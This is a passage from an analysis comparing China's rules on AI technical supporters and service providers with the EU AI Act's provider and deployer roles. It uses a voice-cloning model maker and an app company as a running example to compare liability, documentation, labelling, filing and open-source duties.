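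For copyright claims, liability should match a party's control over the output and its duty of care. *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (刘言, 2026) reports that courts will consider who "fed" the training data to the model, what each party did during generation, what precautions it took and how much it earned. A developer that denies infringement must provide evidence of its data sources and training process. This deals with part of Pi's problem, because M has that evidence and would have to provide it.

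The Opinions treat voice cloning strictly. *以人为本智能向善* (人民法院报, 2026) reports that using someone's voice as training data without consent to produce a recognisable imitation infringes that person's rights in the voice. If M trained the imitation, M is the obvious defendant. If A uploaded the recordings to make a custom voice, much of the blame should shift to A. According to the same article, a developer who releases code modules as free open source and discloses their functions and safety risks may avoid liability. This could help a developer whose model is downloaded by strangers, but the exemption is for code and may not cover a trained model's weights.

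A generative AI service provider can also become liable if it fails to act after a victim notifies it of output that infringes personality rights, such as reputation or privacy. 姜佩杉 (2026), in *技术不是“免责牌”*, reports that the court's judicial committee would not rule out liability, even without a notice, where a company ignored an obvious infringement. M's liability could therefore depend largely on whether complaints that reach A also reach M.

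### The role in later rules and drafts

The category of technical supporter is still absent from the 2025 labelling rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) place duties on service providers, platforms that spread content, app stores and users. The hidden label in a file must include the service provider's name or code. For a recording from A's app, that will normally identify A, so an investigator would need A's help to trace the recording to M. Like everyone else, M is still banned from supplying tools for maliciously removing or forging labels.

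The measures on human-like AI interaction, in force since July 2026, cover services that offer the public sustained emotional interaction, such as AI companions. 解 and colleagues describe the duties under these measures as falling on service providers. One trigger for a security assessment is reaching a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, which A can count but M usually cannot. In describing the April 2026 draft on digital humans, they also mention service providers, service users and platforms that spread content, but no technical supporters. Of the seven sets of rules and drafts in their overview, they mention technical supporters only under the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

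A national AI law could settle the matter, but China had none in early November 2026. 覃建行 (2026) reports in Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* that on 3 November an official of the state planning agency promised faster work on a basic, comprehensive law. Scholars have already proposed texts. An earlier draft, available in English from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, sets out when developers, providers or users are liable for misuse. Under that draft, M would be a developer and A a provider, much as in the Supreme People's Court's Opinions.

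Zhejiang University launched a newer expert draft, with 99 articles and a different organising idea, on 24 September 2026. 孙笑侠, who heads the university's digital law institute, told 红星新闻 (2026), in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布*, that risk comes from a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliable its judgement is and what task people give it. The draft grades all three and allocates duties according to how well they fit together. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (易天一 and 单玉晓, 2026) discusses the draft in terms of AI "operating entities" (运营主体) and service providers, and does not show a separate role for a supplier like M.

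孙's explanation does not settle how M and A would share the work. The draft requires assessing a particular version of a system in a particular use and setting. A chooses the use and the setting, but M knows most about the model's abilities and limits. If the law required only A to do the assessment, A would again depend on M's information.

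## How the role compares with the EU's provider and deployer

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence in force since August 2024, already sets out what a company in M's position must tell a company in A's. It has no role called technical supporter. The two roles it uses most, provider and deployer, match the Chinese roles less closely than their names suggest.

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not anyone pays. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal non-professional activity.

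The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* defines two more terms that matter for M and A. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be integrated into many other systems. A downstream provider is an EU provider whose AI system integrates an AI model, either its own or another company's.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act from 27 July 2026, kept these definitions but postponed several duties and tightened the rules on suppliers. The main dates for companies like M and A are now as follows.

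| Duty | Who has it in the example | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Document the model, inform customers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content (Article 53) | M | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | A | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic output in machine-readable form (Article 50) | A | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by then |
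| Disclose deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest (Article 50) | A business that uses A's app | 2 August 2026 |
| Follow the high-risk rules, including those on role changes and suppliers (Article 25) | Anyone who provides, supplies or deploys a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as screening job applicants; 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |

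### Why the obvious match fails

The technical supporter roughly corresponds to the EU provider. M, which makes the technology, is the EU provider of a general-purpose AI model, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that offering a model through an API counts as placing it on the market. The Chinese service provider corresponds less closely to the EU deployer, even though A puts M's technology to use.

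A service provider under China's rules is usually not a deployer under the EU's. If company A builds an app on company M's model and markets it under its own name, A is also an EU provider, of an AI system. The deployer would be a customer of A, such as an advertising agency that uses the app to voice a commercial, and China's rules class that agency as a service user.

| In the example | Role in China | Role in the EU | Where the match breaks |
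|---|---|---|---|
| M | Technical supporter, and perhaps a service provider under the Interim Measures | EU provider of a general-purpose AI model | A model that only clones voices may be too narrow to count as general-purpose |
| A | Service provider | EU provider of an AI system (a downstream provider) | A is only a deployer if it runs another company's finished product under that company's name |
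| An advertising agency that uses A's app | Service user | Deployer | The agency becomes an EU provider if it turns the app to a high-risk use |
| A private person who uses A's app | Service user | None | The person becomes a deployer by regularly earning money from the activity |
| A bank that builds a tool for its own staff on M's model | Outside the Interim Measures | EU provider and deployer of the tool | The bank is only a deployer if it buys a finished tool |

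A technical supporter in China sometimes corresponds to a provider in the EU, and a Chinese service provider to an EU deployer. Suppose a shop puts M's finished chatbot on its website under M's name. In the EU, M is the provider of the system and the shop is its deployer. In China, the shop is probably the service provider, because it offers the service to the public, and M is its technical supporter. A company's role in the EU can therefore depend on whose name is on the product, while its role in China depends on who provides the service.

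The mismatch is more serious for the narrow voice model. Under the Commission's rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations) and it can generate language, images or video. But a model that passes the test can still fall outside the category if it lacks generality. A small company that supplies A with only a voice-cloning model is clearly a technical supporter in China. In the EU, it may have no duties under Article 53, and perhaps very few under the rest of the Act unless its product counts as a complete AI system.

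*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies six main roles in the Act, including importers, distributors and authorised representatives. These come from product law, where goods often pass through several businesses before reaching a buyer. The Deep Synthesis Provisions have no similar roles, though they give app stores some duties.

### What M must tell A

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires M to give companies that intend to build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own legal duties. According to the Commission's FAQ, this includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications and integration requirements, as well as the type, origin and curation of its data. M must provide this information even if A doesn't ask for it. M must also publish a summary of the model's training content.

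The Deep Synthesis Provisions have no equivalent, so in China A has to negotiate for that information in its contract.

In the EU, A can also complain to the European Commission. Its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites companies in A's position to report a model provider that they believe has broken the rules, including the duty to inform them.

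The EU rule would solve only part of the problem that Pi identified in China, where A can have duties over a model it cannot inspect. With M's documentation, A could describe the training data to an authority in general terms. But Article 53 protects trade secrets, so M does not have to hand over the data itself, and the article does not require M to retrain the model when A finds a fault.

### Who marks synthetic content

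The two sets of rules are probably closest on marking. In both, the company with the app has to mark the output, and a company that supplies only the model does not. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the app company must make sure that software can detect its output as artificial. The model company can help by building marking into its model, but the Article 50 duty applies at the level of the system, so a model company that sells a complete system has the duty as well.

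The EU places a second duty on the deployer. Suppose a campaign consultancy uses A's app to make the fake recording in which a mayor warns that the tap water is unsafe. The consultancy must clearly tell listeners that the recording is artificial by the time they first hear it. It can't rely on A's machine-readable mark, because people can't hear it.

A private person who makes the same recording and posts it for fun is not a deployer and has no duty to disclose it. Probably nobody else has that duty under Article 50 either. In China, A must label the recording no matter who asked for it, so the Chinese rule covers a case that the EU rule seems to miss.

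Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. National authorities will mostly enforce the article, so one of them would supervise A's app. If M launched an app on its own model, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, would generally supervise that app.

### What M files, and when

In China, M has to file its algorithm soon after it starts supplying a service like A's. In the EU, M normally files nothing, but it must keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, testing and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request. If M is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU before it places the model on the market there.

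The exception is a model with "systemic risk", one that is among the most capable and could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. M must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. If the model stays in the category, M has further duties, such as adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

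The two triggers can apply to different companies. A small voice model behind a popular app needs a filing in China but no notification in the EU. A very large model that M sells only to a few film studios must be notified in the EU, but whether it needs a filing in China depends on how Article 19 is read, which is unsettled.

### Moving from one role to another

The EU has explicit rules for companies that change someone else's product. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system if it does any of the following:

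- puts its own name on a system that is already high-risk
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk

Suppose a recruitment firm adapts A's app to rank job applicants. The firm becomes the EU provider of the resulting high-risk system, and A stops being the provider of that system but must still cooperate. Under the 2026 amendments, this cooperation can include technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A can avoid this duty by clearly specifying beforehand that nobody may turn its app into a high-risk system.

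CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that these rules can draw companies outside high-risk fields into supporting companies within them. It also notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems is harder to define. This makes A's position difficult, because an app that can write almost anything has no obvious boundary between its intended purpose and a new one.

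Article 25 does not cover the rebranding of ordinary systems. If company D sells A's voice app under D's name, D's role depends on the EU's general definition of a provider, which includes a company that "has" a system developed. This wording fits a company that commissions an app better than one that only changes the logo, so it is not obvious whether D is a provider.

A different test applies when A modifies M's model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat A as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If M used 6 × 10²⁴ operations, A would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁴, far more than ordinary fine-tuning on a set of voice recordings requires. Even then, A would only have to document its own changes and new training data.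 The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

A can also become the model's provider without modifying it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that this happens if M has explicitly excluded its use in the EU and A builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway.

The Chinese texts have no such rules. These rules are less necessary there because if A starts selling its voice function to other companies' apps, it becomes a technical supporter for those apps without any special provision. However, the Chinese texts lack a way to divide responsibility for a model that two companies have trained. Article 14 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions gives both M and A duties over training data. It seems sensible to hold each responsible for the data it used, but the article does not specify this.

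### Component suppliers and open source

The closest EU counterpart to the technical supporter may be the third-party supplier described in Article 25(4), a role the Act does not name. The article covers any third party that supplies "an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components, or processes" for a high-risk system. This is nearly as broad as "technical support", and "services" could include renting out servers. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the list and made breaches punishable by fines.

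The duty under Article 25(4) is much narrower than a technical supporter's. It requires the supplier and the high-risk system's provider to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. M needs such an agreement with A if A sells a recruitment tool built on M's model, but not if A sells only its ordinary voice app.

Developers who offer components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty, but the exemption excludes general-purpose models, which have a separate exemption in Article 53. If M releases its model under such a licence and publishes the weights and the information on architecture and use, it need not prepare documentation for the AI Office or for A. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. Models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption, and according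 to the Commission's FAQ, neither does a model that M charges for.

The Deep Synthesis Provisions do not make clear whether a developer that releases open weights is a technical supporter. Under the EU's AI Act, such a developer is a provider if it releases the weights in the EU as a commercial activity, because making a model available for download counts as placing it on the market. Under the Act's open-source exemption, however, a company that builds on the model has no right to the documentation that a closed supplier would have to give it.

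An open-source licence would help A less. The Act generally exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but not those covered by Article 50, so A would still have to mark the recordings.

### Products and online services

Most of these differences follow from what each set of rules regulates. The AI Act is mainly a product law. Its duties begin when a company places a model or system on the market or puts it into service, and they increase with the risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* describe four risk categories for AI systems. The Chinese rules regulate online information services, and their heaviest duties apply to services that can influence or mobilise the public.

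A tool that a company uses internally to reject job applicants is high-risk in the EU, but it falls outside the Interim Measures because the public never uses it. A chatbot that discusses politics with millions of people is mainly subject to transparency duties in the EU, but in China it needs a filing and a security assessment, and its operator must control its output.

The contrast is easy to overstate, because the EU's definition of systemic risk includes a model's reach and its effects on society as a whole. Article 50 also sets a special rule for texts that inform the public. Pi notes that Articles 3 and 16 of China's Interim Measures call for "categorized and graded governance", which allows rules that vary with risk.

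Pi's comparison also suggests that the two systems once had the same weakness. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not address foundation models, and Pi argues that it would have left companies that adapt them responsible for the model makers' design decisions. Pi makes much the same criticism of the Interim Measures. Later amendments to the EU proposal gave model makers nine duties, and Pi recommends that China follow this example by replacing the single "provider" role with upstream model providers and "downstream deployers".

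Pi's recommendation needs some updating because it compared the Chinese rules with a draft of the EU AI Act. Pi singled out the duties to manage risks and test the model, but in the final Act these apply mainly to models with systemic risk, so developers of ordinary models have lighter duties than Pi expected. Most of the companies Pi calls downstream deployers are providers under the final Act, so if China copied Pi's terms, a Chinese "deployer" would usually be a provider in the EU.

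*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares eight jurisdictions, including China and the EU, by their whole sets of policies. It warns that comparing only the best-known document can hide both strengths and gaps. That applies here, because the Deep Synthesis Provisions, read without the later filing rules and court guidance, make the Chinese system look further from the EU's than it is.
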